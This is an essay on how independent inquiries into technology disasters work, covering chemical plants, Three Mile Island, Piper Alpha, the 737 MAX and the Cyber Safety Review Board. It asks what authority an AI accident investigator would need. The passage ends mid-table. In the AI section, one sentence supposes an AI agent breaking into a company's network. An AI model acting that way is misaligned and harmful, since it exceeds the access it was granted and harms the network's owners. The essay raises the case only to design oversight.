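# Investigating Catastrophic Technology Failures: How Independent Inquiries Work and How to Give One Authority over AI in Advance

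## What an accident investigation is for, and who else examines a disaster

An accident investigation is an organised attempt to find out how and why something went wrong, usually after people have died or nearly died. Governments run such investigations for air crashes, derailments, shipwrecks, chemical releases and nuclear accidents. In its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States, traces its origins to 1926, when Congress told the Department of Commerce to investigate the causes of aircraft accidents.

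A safety investigation, in the strict sense, aims to prevent a recurrence and leaves blame and liability to others. Regulators, prosecutors, lawyers for the injured and legislators also examine a large disaster, usually at the same site and for their own reasons. They can reach different conclusions about the same event without any of them making a mistake.

### One explosion and five processes

Imagine that a reactor at an American chemical plant explodes. Five workers die and a toxic cloud drifts over the nearest town. Eight months earlier, a contractor had warned the plant's managers that a pressure-relief valve was sticking, and they had put off the repair until the next planned shutdown. Five processes may follow, which the table describes as they work in the United States. Other legal systems divide the work somewhat differently.

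| Process | Purpose | Powers | Standard of proof | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety investigation | Prevent a recurrence | Entry to the site, samples, subpoenas for witnesses and documents | No fixed standard; investigators report a "probable cause" | Public report with safety recommendations |
| Regulatory enforcement | Make companies obey existing rules | Inspections, interviews, demands for documents | More likely than not, if the company appeals | Citations, fines, orders to correct hazards |
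| Criminal prosecution | Punish crimes | Search warrants, grand-jury subpoenas, arrest | Beyond reasonable doubt | Verdict and sentence |
| Civil lawsuit | Compensate people for harm | Demands for the other side's documents, questioning under oath | More likely than not | Damages or a settlement |
| Public or legislative inquiry | Give the public an account and judge whether laws or institutions should change | Whatever its founding instrument grants, often subpoenas and sworn hearings | No fixed standard | Report or hearing record, proposals for legislation |

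The safety investigators for a chemical explosion come from the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency with fewer than 50 employees. The statute in the board's *Legislative Authority* requires it to determine and publish the facts and the "cause or probable cause" of any accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial property damage. (Probable cause here means the most likely explanation, not the legal standard American police must meet to make an arrest.) The board's staff can enter the site, inspect records, take samples and summon witnesses, but they cannot fine the company for the explosion. At the imagined plant, they would ask why the valve stuck, why putting off the repair had seemed acceptable, and whether other plants use the same valve. Their report would include safety recommendations, which are proposed changes, usually nonbinding, addressed to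 named recipients.

The regulator's inspectors ask whether the company broke an existing rule. On May 26, 2026, for example, a tank ruptured at the Nippon Dynawave pulp mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers and injuring 12. It released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a caustic solution that mills use to cook wood chips. The state's workplace-safety agency opened an investigation the same day. KLOG's *Nippon Dynawave Disaster Update One Week Later* (2026) reported that the agency had 180 days by law. The agency announced its results on day 178.

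Inspectors from the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries had interviewed more than 70 witnesses and reviewed more than 40,000 documents, according to the department's *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties* (2026). They cited 75 violations, with penalties of $9.18 million. The agency counted 43 of these for a single failure, one for each week the company kept the tank in service, unchanged, after a report that its walls were too thin. It classed these 43 as willful, by which it means that the employer knowingly failed to comply with safety rules or was plainly indifferent to them. Nippon Dynawave disputes that label and plans to appeal, according to WFTV's *Officials*, an Associated Press story of November 2026.

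Most of those citations did not depend on knowing exactly how the tank failed. Running it for 43 weeks with walls below the minimum thickness would have broken the rules even if the tank had held. The state agency offered a physical explanation, that the pressure of the liquid exceeded the strength of the thinning walls, but the safety investigation was slower. In August the Chemical Safety Board was still determining the cause, according to PBS News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026), and in November the company said the forensic examination was incomplete.

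The two kinds of inquiry overlap, and the White House has argued for closing the Chemical Safety Board because it sees the board as duplicating the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. Longview lends this some support, since the state inspectors and the federal board arrived at the same warnings about the tank's walls. Jordan Barab, a former deputy assistant secretary at OSHA, replied in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026) that the board can look at causes that no regulation covers, such as fatigue or a change of management.

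At Longview, an obvious candidate for such a cause is the location of the break room. KLCC's *‘Something dramatically wrong’* (2026) reported that the tank stood next to the break room and failed at about 7:15 in the morning, during a shift change, when more workers than usual were on site. The 75 citations cover the tank, the mill's other tanks and the emergency response, but not the break room's location. The federal board's mandate is wide enough to include it, though the board may or may not take it up.

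Prosecutors come in when someone may have committed a crime. At the imagined plant, they would have to charge either the company or a person, and in most serious cases prove what that defendant knew about the valve or recklessly ignored. They have the strongest investigative powers of anyone on the site, but they also meet the most silence, because individual suspects may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them. The Washington agency said it had found willful violations that contributed directly to the deaths at Longview, so it would refer the case to prosecutors, who decide whether to charge anyone.

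Families can sue without waiting for any of this. Within a week of the Longview rupture, at least two families had retained attorneys, and the mother of two brothers who died there has since filed a wrongful-death suit. In the invented case, the families' lawyers would demand the maintenance records, question the managers under oath, and try to show that the company's negligence more likely than not caused the deaths. They could not rely on the Chemical Safety Board's report, because the statute bars the board's conclusions from damages suits. Federal regulations let the board's staff testify to what they saw first-hand, but only in depositions or written answers. If the company settles, the families may receive money while the documents stay private.

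An inquiry by a legislature or a specially appointed commission has the broadest remit of the five. Its members can ask whether the regulator did its job well or whether the town should have had a siren. Legislators can also introduce a bill themselves. OPB's *Washington lawmaker proposes paper mill tank regulation after deadly Longview disaster* (2026), published four months after the Longview rupture, describes a proposed law that would let the state's labor department inspect and certify pulp-mill tanks. No state agency regulates the safety of these tanks, as Goldstein-Street explains in *Longview senator plans bill to address fatal WA tank implosion*.

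### Giving an account and bearing the consequences

In the first week after the rupture, a spokesman for the mill workers' union told reporters that he understood the need for answers and accountability. Mark Bovens's definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) helps to distinguish the two, which people often treat as one demand. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition fits a chemical company just as well.

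The definition is narrower than everyday usage. A company that publishes a candid account of the explosion on its website is being transparent, but Bovens does not count this as accountability because no particular forum can question the company about it. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from volunteering information.

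The forum that hears the account can leave the consequences to another body. Bovens cites ombudsmen and audit offices, which can expose mismanagement but usually rely on parliament to apply pressure. Similarly, a plant's managers must answer a safety board's questions and the board judges the cause, but other bodies impose any fine, conviction or damages. A regulator can also be the actor that must give an account. When the Chemical Safety Board recommends a rule to the EPA, the head of the agency must reply in writing within 180 days and give reasons for any refusal.

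Bovens also describes a "problem of many eyes", in which an organisation answers to several forums at once, each requiring different information and applying different criteria. If the manager who postponed the valve repair frankly explains why the delay seemed reasonable, that may be some of the most useful information the safety investigators receive, but a prosecutor can use it as evidence that the manager knew the valve needed repair.

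### Standing boards, ad hoc commissions and the NTSB

The Chemical Safety Board is a standing board, which means it exists before the accidents it investigates. A government creates an ad hoc commission for a single event after it has happened, as President Obama did after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. The difference matters most in the first days. The Chemical Safety Board launched its Longview inquiry within a day, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. At that point an ad hoc commission has no staff or office, and the government still has to decide to create it, choose its members and write its terms of reference. But the government can fit the commission's membership and scope to the event.

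A standing board needs money even in quiet years. As the board's investigators began work at Longview, a committee of the US House of Representatives was about to debate cutting the board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported that the committee eventually approved $14 million.

Congress modelled the Chemical Safety Board on the NTSB, the usual template for such bodies. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines, and since 2022 its mission has included commercial space flight. The president nominates people to its five board seats, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. It has roughly 400 staff, and its budget in the mid-2020s was about $140 million a year. The NTSB told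 Congress that in 2025 it launched 242 domestic investigations, adopted 1,436 reports and issued 131 safety recommendations. It may not write safety regulations, fine a company, ground an aircraft type or force anyone to adopt a recommendation, and it does not decide who is liable. But it can criticise the regulator. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight, and it listed ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration as a contributing factor.

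### What an investigator of AI would need settled in advance

No board of this kind exists for artificial intelligence, and an AI accident would leave different evidence behind. The companies at the centre of it would probably be frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model consists largely of its model weights, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can run the model without them. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, so its errors can reach other people's computers. The transcript is the record of what the agent received, wrote and did during a run. An investigator would want the transcript and the weights for much the same reasons that an air crash investigator wants the flight recorder and the aircraft. But both are often on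 the developer's own computers, where an outsider cannot see them without the developer's cooperation or a legal order.

Anyone who wants to give an investigator authority before such an accident has to settle seven questions, and the chemical plant raises nearly all of them.

- Who opens the investigation, and on what trigger (the condition that allows or obliges a body to begin)? The Chemical Safety Board's statute covers releases that kill or injure. It also covers some near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Somebody would have to write the equivalent for an AI agent that breaks into a company's network and hurts nobody.
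- Who controls the investigators? This includes who appoints them, who pays them and who can dismiss them.
- What can they obtain? Without compulsory powers, meaning legal powers to demand documents, testimony, entry and physical or digital evidence, they depend on what the company chooses to hand over.
- How do they establish the cause? An engineer can measure the thickness of a tank wall. There is no comparable gauge for a tendency that a model picked up in training.
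- How may other people use the findings, above all prosecutors and the lawyers in a damages suit?
- Who must reply to the recommendations, by when, and with what reasons?
- What happens across borders? The imagined explosion leaves its wreckage, witnesses and victims in one country. With an AI agent, the developer, the computers that ran it and the people it harmed could be in three.

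## Four disasters whose investigations changed the law

Setting up an investigator in advance takes money and political effort, and it makes sense only if investigations change what happens afterwards. People who believe they do usually cite cases in which a disaster led to an inquiry and the inquiry led to new rules. Four of the best known involve American steamboats, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Boeing 737 MAX. New rules followed an investigation in all four, but it is harder to tell how much of the change the investigators caused, and the amount varies from case to case.

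### Steamboat boilers

Many American steamboats of the early nineteenth century used high-pressure boilers, which were light and powerful but sometimes exploded. By 1838 explosions had killed more than 2,000 Americans, if newspaper counts from the time are roughly right. Engineers disagreed about the cause. Some simply blamed excess pressure, while others thought that water broke down into explosive hydrogen on red-hot iron, or that water pumped into an overheated boiler turned to steam all at once.

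In 1824 the House of Representatives discussed a ban on high-pressure steamboat engines. The resolution died because little time remained in the session and members had almost no information about boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. That same year, Philadelphia mechanics and inventors founded the Franklin Institute to promote the mechanical arts. The institute investigated boiler explosions from 1830 to 1837.

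The Franklin Institute's committee had no legal powers and could not board a vessel or summon an engineer, so it gathered accounts by post. The letters in its *Explosions of Steam Boilers* came from as far apart as Rhode Island and the river town of New Albany, Indiana. The US Treasury then paid for experiments, which historians usually count as the first federally funded technical research.

John Burke describes those experiments in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). The committee tested the popular theories one at a time. When its members injected water into overheated steam, the pressure fell. The gas they collected from red-hot iron did not explode. They also raised the pressure in boilers gradually until they burst, and the explosions were violent even without an exotic cause. Engineers checked the water level by opening small taps on the boiler, called gauge cocks, which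 the committee found were unreliable when the water foamed. The committee published its experiments in 1836 and a study of the strength of boiler metals in 1837, and it proposed a law.

Brockman records, in a book on the reports and the Senate debates, that a bill was before Congress by December 1837. On April 25, 1838, the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 160 of an estimated 300 passengers, and Congress passed the first Steamboat Act on July 7. The New England Historical Society's *Flashback Photo* links the explosion to the Act. The Act required boiler inspections every six months and made an explosion evidence of negligence in a lawsuit unless the owner could show otherwise. But it set no test that a boiler had to pass, and it required owners to employ skilful engineers without defining skill. Brockman's chapter on the results is titled "The Law Didn't Work".

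The Act of 1852 was much stronger. It required yearly pressure tests and licences for engineers and pilots, capped working pressure, and created a federal inspection service. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, describes these changes as radical and recounts the fight over one safety device that the Treasury introduced under the Act. Explosions fell sharply after 1852, which had not happened after 1838, although steamboat travel had already been getting safer per passenger mile. The effective law came 22 years after the Institute began its inquiry.

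### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania began at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then failed to close. The operators thought it had shut because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only whether the control system was signaling the valve to open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. From the reading on another instrument, the operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. The plant released little radiation.

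President Carter appointed a 12-member commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Congress granted it subpoena power within weeks, and its remit included the regulator's licensing, inspection and enforcement. Its staff took more than 150 depositions, and it reported at the end of October, seven months after the accident.

The commission blamed "people-related problems and not equipment problems", as quoted in Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. It was blaming more people than the operators. A valve had stuck open in the same way at an Ohio reactor in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That plant was running at low power and came to no serious harm. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then warned in a memo that the same mistake at another plant could uncover the core. The memo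 circulated inside the company for 13 months, and no new instructions reached Three Mile Island. This was the commission's most useful discovery, because it moved attention from one crew's mistakes to the industry's lack of a dependable way to share lessons from near misses.

Most of the reforms that followed were administrative. The commission wanted to replace the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with an agency under a single head. Carter kept the five members but gave the chair more authority, through a reorganisation plan that took effect in 1980. That year the NRC also issued a long action plan on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, which plants spent much of the next decade carrying out. In *Three Mile Island*, the former NRC historian J. Samuel Walker calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

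The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* stated that meeting government rules did not guarantee safety, and that the nuclear industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities founded in 1979, took on this job. Its inspectors visit each plant and report in confidence to the company's senior executives, who also learn how their plants compare with all the others.

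### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, run by Occidental Petroleum. On July 6, 1988, gas leaked from a pump and ignited. The fire ruptured the gas pipelines that connected Piper to neighbouring platforms, and 167 men died.

The British government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses. Most of the platform lay on the seabed, so he relied heavily on survivors and on tests that reconstructed the leak. He concluded that a pressure safety valve was away for maintenance and a metal disc covered the gap. According to the Press and Journal, the shift handover and the permit system (the paperwork that tells workers which equipment is out of service) had both failed, so the night shift started the pump without knowing that the valve was missing.

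Cullen went further and asked why nobody had noticed that the permit system was failing. Inspectors from the Department of Energy had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, and the courts had convicted Occidental over some of them. But according to the minister's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1990), Cullen thought the inspection system put too little emphasis on how Occidental managed safety. He also found that senior managers had been too easily satisfied that all was well. The Department of Energy also oversaw oil production, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice.

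Cullen's report appeared on November 12, 1990, 28 months after the disaster. It made 106 recommendations, and Barrell (1992) records that the government accepted all of them immediately. The central recommendation was to require a safety case, a document in which a platform's operator identifies the hazards and shows how it will control them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* explains that the operator must also show that it manages safety adequately and that the crew would have a temporary refuge from fire and explosion. The regulator reviews the case and can reject it. Previously, the government prescribed equipment, and a company could meet each requirement without anyone asking what might destroy the platform.

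Cullen also wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land, to take over from the Department of Energy. It did so on April 1, 1991, less than five months after the report. Introducing the safety case took longer. The regulations reached Parliament in 1992, but operators did not complete the change until November 1995, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). The last of four new sets of regulations reached Parliament in March 1996, nearly eight years after the fire.

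### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A second crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157, and regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. In both accidents a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

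At least half a dozen inquiries ran in parallel. The Indonesian and Ethiopian accident authorities had the flight recorders and the wreckage. The NTSB assisted them, and in September 2019 it issued its own recommendations on how manufacturers predict pilots' reactions to a failure. Specialists from ten aviation authorities, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviewed how the FAA had certified the aircraft. The Department of Transportation appointed a committee of experts and asked its inspector general to investigate, and federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. The House transportation committee investigated for 18 months. It could subpoena internal documents, and whistleblowers came to it.

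The accident investigators explained how the aircraft had crashed, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) showed what Boeing and the FAA had known. The aircraft was the twelfth variation on a 1960s design, and Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots onto it without expensive simulator training. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also obtained an FAA analysis from after the first crash, which estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots about the problem and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

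These findings stemmed from a policy Congress had favoured, under which the FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. A law enacted three weeks before the first crash had expanded this delegation. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* discusses the risks of the practice. Congress reversed direction in December 2020, 26 months after the first crash and 21 months after the second, with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their flight controls, and orders a review of the assumptions about how pilots respond.

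The Act has had a mixed record. Two years later, Congress waived the Act's cockpit-alert deadline for two more versions of the MAX, with conditions. When the door plug came off a 737-9 in 2024, the NTSB again found the FAA's oversight ineffective.

### Whether the investigations caused the reforms

These four cases cannot show that investigations generally lead to reform, because inquiries that led to no reform are rarely remembered or included in lists like this one. A fair test would also need disasters that were followed by a good report but no new law, and disasters that were followed by a new law without much of an investigation.

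The academic literature has a milder form of the same problem. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, examines government responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. In its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow. They studied how regulation changes after a crisis and did not try to measure how often it does. They also repeat a complaint by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin that the link between crisis and regulation is so widely accepted that hardly anyone has examined it.

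Balleisen and colleagues offer some counterexamples. Mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps produced no significant regulatory change, though Katrina is debatable, since Congress reorganised the federal emergency agency in 2006. The American acid rain programme of 1990 came about without a preceding crisis. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 is a closer comparison with Piper Alpha. A presidential commission investigated it thoroughly and reported within nine months. The Interior Department broke up its offshore regulator and tightened the drilling rules, but Congress passed no general law on offshore safety. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists the spill, with a question mark, as a case of limited or cosmetic change.

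Reform can also come with little investigation. In the early 1960s, Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had stalled. Then news broke that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad, and in 1962 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. The country did not need a commission to establish how the harm had happened, and Kefauver's bill already contained most of the remedy.

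The thalidomide scandal was what the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls a *focusing event*, a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such an event pushes its subject up the political agenda and strengthens the groups that already wanted change. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland distinguishes this attention from learning. He counts a new law as evidence of learning only if people discussed why the disaster happened and the law deals with those causes.

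Balleisen, drawing on work by Birkland and Warnement, writes that a series of crises also makes significant change more likely, because each new event adds political pressure and gives people a chance to refine their ideas. The 737 MAX fits this pattern. After the first crash, the FAA issued instructions to pilots, and the aircraft kept flying. It was grounded after the second crash, before any of the inquiries had published a final report. The steamboat law of 1852 likewise followed many more explosions and came 16 years after the Franklin Institute published its findings.

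Some of the reforms usually credited to these inquiries began before the inquiries had finished. The utilities had already decided to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations when the Kemeny Commission recommended that the nuclear industry set up a body to enforce its own standards, and the commission mentioned the institute as suitable for the role. Utility executives knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. The NRC's staff had also proposed its first set of urgent changes in July 1979, three months before the commission finished. In Britain, the government required emergency shut-off valves on offshore pipelines in 1989, while Cullen was still hearing evidence.

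The steamboat *Moselle* exploded in April 1838, but a steamboat bill had been before Congress since the previous December. The explosion may well have hurried the vote, but it did not prompt the bill.

### What the investigators added to public anger

Public anger puts pressure on a government to act, but the government still has to work out what to do. At the time of the House resolution of 1824, for example, members were worried enough to discuss banning high-pressure engines but knew too little about boilers to go further. The Franklin Institute later gave Congress a specific mechanism that an inspector could test for, excess pressure in boilers that were often weak or badly tended. Engineers could not settle other parts of the argument over steamboats, such as how far federal power extended over private property, which is one reason an excellent technical report led to a poor law in 1838.

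The commission that investigated Three Mile Island changed the target of reform by explaining how the accident happened. The accident had made people afraid of nuclear power itself, and many wanted a halt to new plants. The commission did not recommend a moratorium, and its account of confused operators and lost warnings pointed towards training and the sharing of experience. Without that account, regulators would still have replaced or modified relief valves, but they would have had less reason to redesign control rooms.

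An investigator can also recommend a particular remedy, and Piper Alpha is the strongest example. The fire killed 167 men and would have led to tougher rules under almost any circumstances, but the obvious response was more inspection and more detailed requirements. Cullen argued instead for the safety case and a different regulator, and Britain had both within a few years. Large chemical plants on land had already been writing similar safety reports since the mid-1980s, and two trade unionists on a government committee had asked for the HSE to take over offshore safety in 1980. This fits another of Balleisen's conditions for significant change, that a crisis opens the way for reforms that somebody had already worked on and failed to pass. Cullen chose these remedies and explained how they would have addressed the failures on the platform. Operators came to support the new regulator too,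 and Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (1990) reported that they hoped for a prompt transfer to the HSE.

The 737 MAX case is harder to judge because the same committee investigated the crashes and wrote the House bill, so its remedies were bound to resemble its findings. The other inquiries provide a partial check. The transportation department's expert committee reported in January 2020 that the certification system was sound and defended delegation, while the international review found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS. Congress followed the more critical account. It might have done so anyway, since elections were approaching and victims' families were attending the hearings. But it is hard to imagine Congress requiring the disclosure of information about flight controls without the documents showing what Boeing had withheld.

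In the same case, Republicans on the committee called the Democratic staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, although their leaders co-sponsored the bill and the House passed it without a recorded vote. A report signed by a judge or a mixed commission can more easily avoid that charge. Jordan Tama's *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* (2014) argues that reform after a crisis often stalls because nobody can agree on a proposal, and that a bipartisan commission can solve this by giving politicians a single one to support. Tama tested the idea on a data set of American commissions and found that they catalyse reform "with surprising frequency". In The Wilson Quarterly (2011), he reported that more than two-thirds of the panels he had studied were unanimous.

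Two objections weaken this evidence. *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) reports four survey experiments that give reason to doubt that the public finds commissions more credible than other forms of presidential action. Tama's argument could still hold if commissions persuade legislators. The second objection is more serious: governments decide when to appoint a commission, and they do so with their own interests in mind. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, examines how governments use expert commissions to manage blame after critical events, and when delegating to experts becomes too risky for them. If governments appoint commissions mainly under heavy pressure, that pressure may also produce the reform, in which case the correlation between commissions and reform will overstate what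 the commissions achieved.

A standing board partly avoids this difficulty, since it does not need a politician to decide that a particular disaster deserves an inquiry. *Policy Shock* recommends standing expert agencies for learning from crises, and its chapter *Institutional Mechanisms for Investigating the Regulatory Implications of a Major Crisis* (2017) covers commissions of inquiry and safety boards. The four cases lend that recommendation little direct support, because a private society, a presidential commission, a judge and a congressional committee produced the best-known reports, and standing boards played a large part only in the 737 MAX case. Bennear (2014), in *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, also did not treat the form of the body as enough, and contrasted the NTSB's success with the Chemical Safety Board's troubles under poor leadership. Even when a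 standing board identifies a hazard early, it can still have to wait for a focusing event before anyone acts. The NTSB had recommended cockpit traffic displays for years before the 2025 midair collision over Washington.

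## Authority created before a disaster and authority created after it

Anyone may ask questions about an accident, as the Franklin Institute did by post and a newspaper or university could do today. An official investigator usually also needs a right to enter the site, money for staff, and some way to make an unwilling company answer. Governments often grant these at different times, so an inquiry can exist for months before it can demand documents.

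In the United States, a president can create a commission by executive order and tell federal agencies to help it. But the president cannot give it congressional funding or subpoena power, as ProPublica noted in an article about one body created this way. Congress can provide both by passing a law. Congressional committees already have subpoena power and can start investigating at once, but politicians run them.

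In Britain, the Inquiries Act 2005 lets a minister set up a statutory inquiry without asking Parliament for a new law. The inquiry's chair can demand documents and summon witnesses. A minister can also start with an informal inquiry, which has no such powers, and convert it into a statutory one later.

A legislature gives a standing board its powers by statute before an accident, so nobody has to negotiate them during the emergency.

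### Delays after five disasters

The table shows the number of days from each event to the legal step that created an inquiry, and then to the step that gave it compulsory powers. The Post Office scandal and the pandemic did not happen on a single day, so their starting dates are a matter of choice.

| Event | Counting from | Inquiry created | Compulsory powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island | March 28, 1979 | 14 days (April 11, 1979) | 56 days (May 23, 1979) |
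| September 11 attacks | September 11, 2001 | 442 days (November 27, 2002) | 442 days (same law) |
| Deepwater Horizon | April 20, 2010 | 31 days (May 21, 2010) | Never |
| Post Office Horizon software | December 16, 2019 (High Court judgment) | 288 days (September 29, 2020) | 533 days (June 1, 2021) |
| COVID-19 in the United States | March 11, 2020 (WHO describes a pandemic) | Never | Never |

After Three Mile Island, President Carter created a commission by executive order, and Congress gave it subpoena power by joint resolution six weeks later. The September 11 commission took much longer to create. The White House at first opposed an independent inquiry, the intelligence committees of Congress ran their own, and victims' families campaigned for something broader. Congress eventually created the commission and gave it subpoena power in the same law. Of the commissions that followed single-day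 disasters, it took the longest to start and was the only one with full powers from its first day.

President Obama created a commission within about a month of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In June 2010 the House voted 420 to 1 to give it subpoena power, but the Senate never passed the bill, so the commission had to rely on cooperation and on evidence that other investigators were collecting. Halliburton, the contractor that had cemented the well, gave the commission cement ingredients from its own stock, and a Chevron laboratory found that cement mixed from them was unstable. The commission could make this important finding only because Halliburton agreed to hand over the samples.

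Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, showed shortfalls in branch accounts that often did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. The table measures the delay from the judgment in which the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls. Measured from the first prosecutions, around 2000, the delay is about twenty years.

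The government's first Horizon inquiry had no compulsory powers, and the main group of wronged sub-postmasters refused to take part. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and within a month the minister announced that the inquiry would become statutory. The Inquiries Act would have allowed a statutory inquiry from the beginning, so the 245 days it spent without powers were a political choice.

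The United States nearly created a COVID-19 commission. In 2022 a Senate committee approved a bipartisan bill that included one, modelled on the September 11 commission. Congress enacted much of the bill that December but left the commission out. Philip Zelikow, who had directed the September 11 commission's staff, had already gathered a group of experts to prepare for an official inquiry. They published their own book in 2023 but never had the power to demand documents. House subcommittees had that power and investigated parts of the subject, but along party lines.

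Five famous cases cannot establish how long such delays usually last, but they show that when authority is created after a disaster, the people who must grant it may be among those the inquiry would examine. The September 11 commission was going to ask what the White House had known, and the British government owned the Post Office. This conflict of interest does not always cause delay, since Carter took only two weeks to appoint a commission that would criticise a federal regulator. But it makes the start of an inquiry depend on who is in office and how exposed they feel.

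### Authority that existed mainly on paper

Passing a law in advance does not guarantee a working investigator either. President George H. W. Bush signed the act that created the Chemical Safety Board on November 15, 1990, but the board had no money to carry out its mandate and did not open until January 1998. In 1995 the Clinton administration decided to do without the board and left its work to the regulators, the EPA and OSHA. That April an explosion at the Napp Technologies plant in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers. The two agencies investigated it together, even though Congress had wanted a separate body that could examine the regulators' own rules.

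The Cyber Safety Review Board, by contrast, opened fairly quickly but had a weak legal basis. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian intelligence used software from the company SolarWinds to get into US government agencies. The order, in the Federal Register (2021), left the Secretary of Homeland Security to choose the private-sector members, designate the chair and decide every two years whether to extend the board. The board began its first review in February 2022, with 15 unpaid members, eight from government and seven from industry. It had no full-time staff of its own.

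It completed three reviews:

- The first, published in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, a free piece of software that runs on millions of computers. The board found no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw and made 19 recommendations.
- The second, published in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, an extortion group whose victims, according to CISA (2024), included healthcare, government and manufacturing organisations. CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency, which housed the board.
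- The third, published in April 2024, covered a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese state hackers read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The board blamed a "cascade of security failures at Microsoft" and called the company's security culture inadequate.

The board's third review was its closest to an air crash investigation. Microsoft said it would carry out all the recommendations, and its president appeared before a House committee. So a board without subpoena power could publish a severe report on one of the world's largest companies, but Microsoft had cooperated. Its president warned afterwards that other companies might not, because executives of competing firms sat on the board.

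The board saw this weakness from its first case. In its report on that case, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) said that more than 80 companies had responded to its questions and that some organisations had refused to answer some or all of them. It called Log4j an "easy" case for cooperation because few of the companies involved were under investigation. It expected more resistance when an incident centred on one organisation with something to hide. The order had allowed 90 days for the first review, but the board needed nearly 136. CISA was supposed to provide five full-time employees, but the members, all senior executives with other jobs, had to fill gaps in their own time.

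The board asked Congress for a statute, and in March 2023 the Department of Homeland Security submitted a draft, according to CISA's *2023 Year in Review* (2024). The draft, which CISA published as *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, would have changed some features of the board and kept others.

| | Under the 2021 order | Under the 2023 draft bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Executive order, with renewal every two years | Statute |
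| Who could start a review | The president or the Secretary; a very serious incident was also supposed to start one | The president, the Secretary, or two-thirds of the board |
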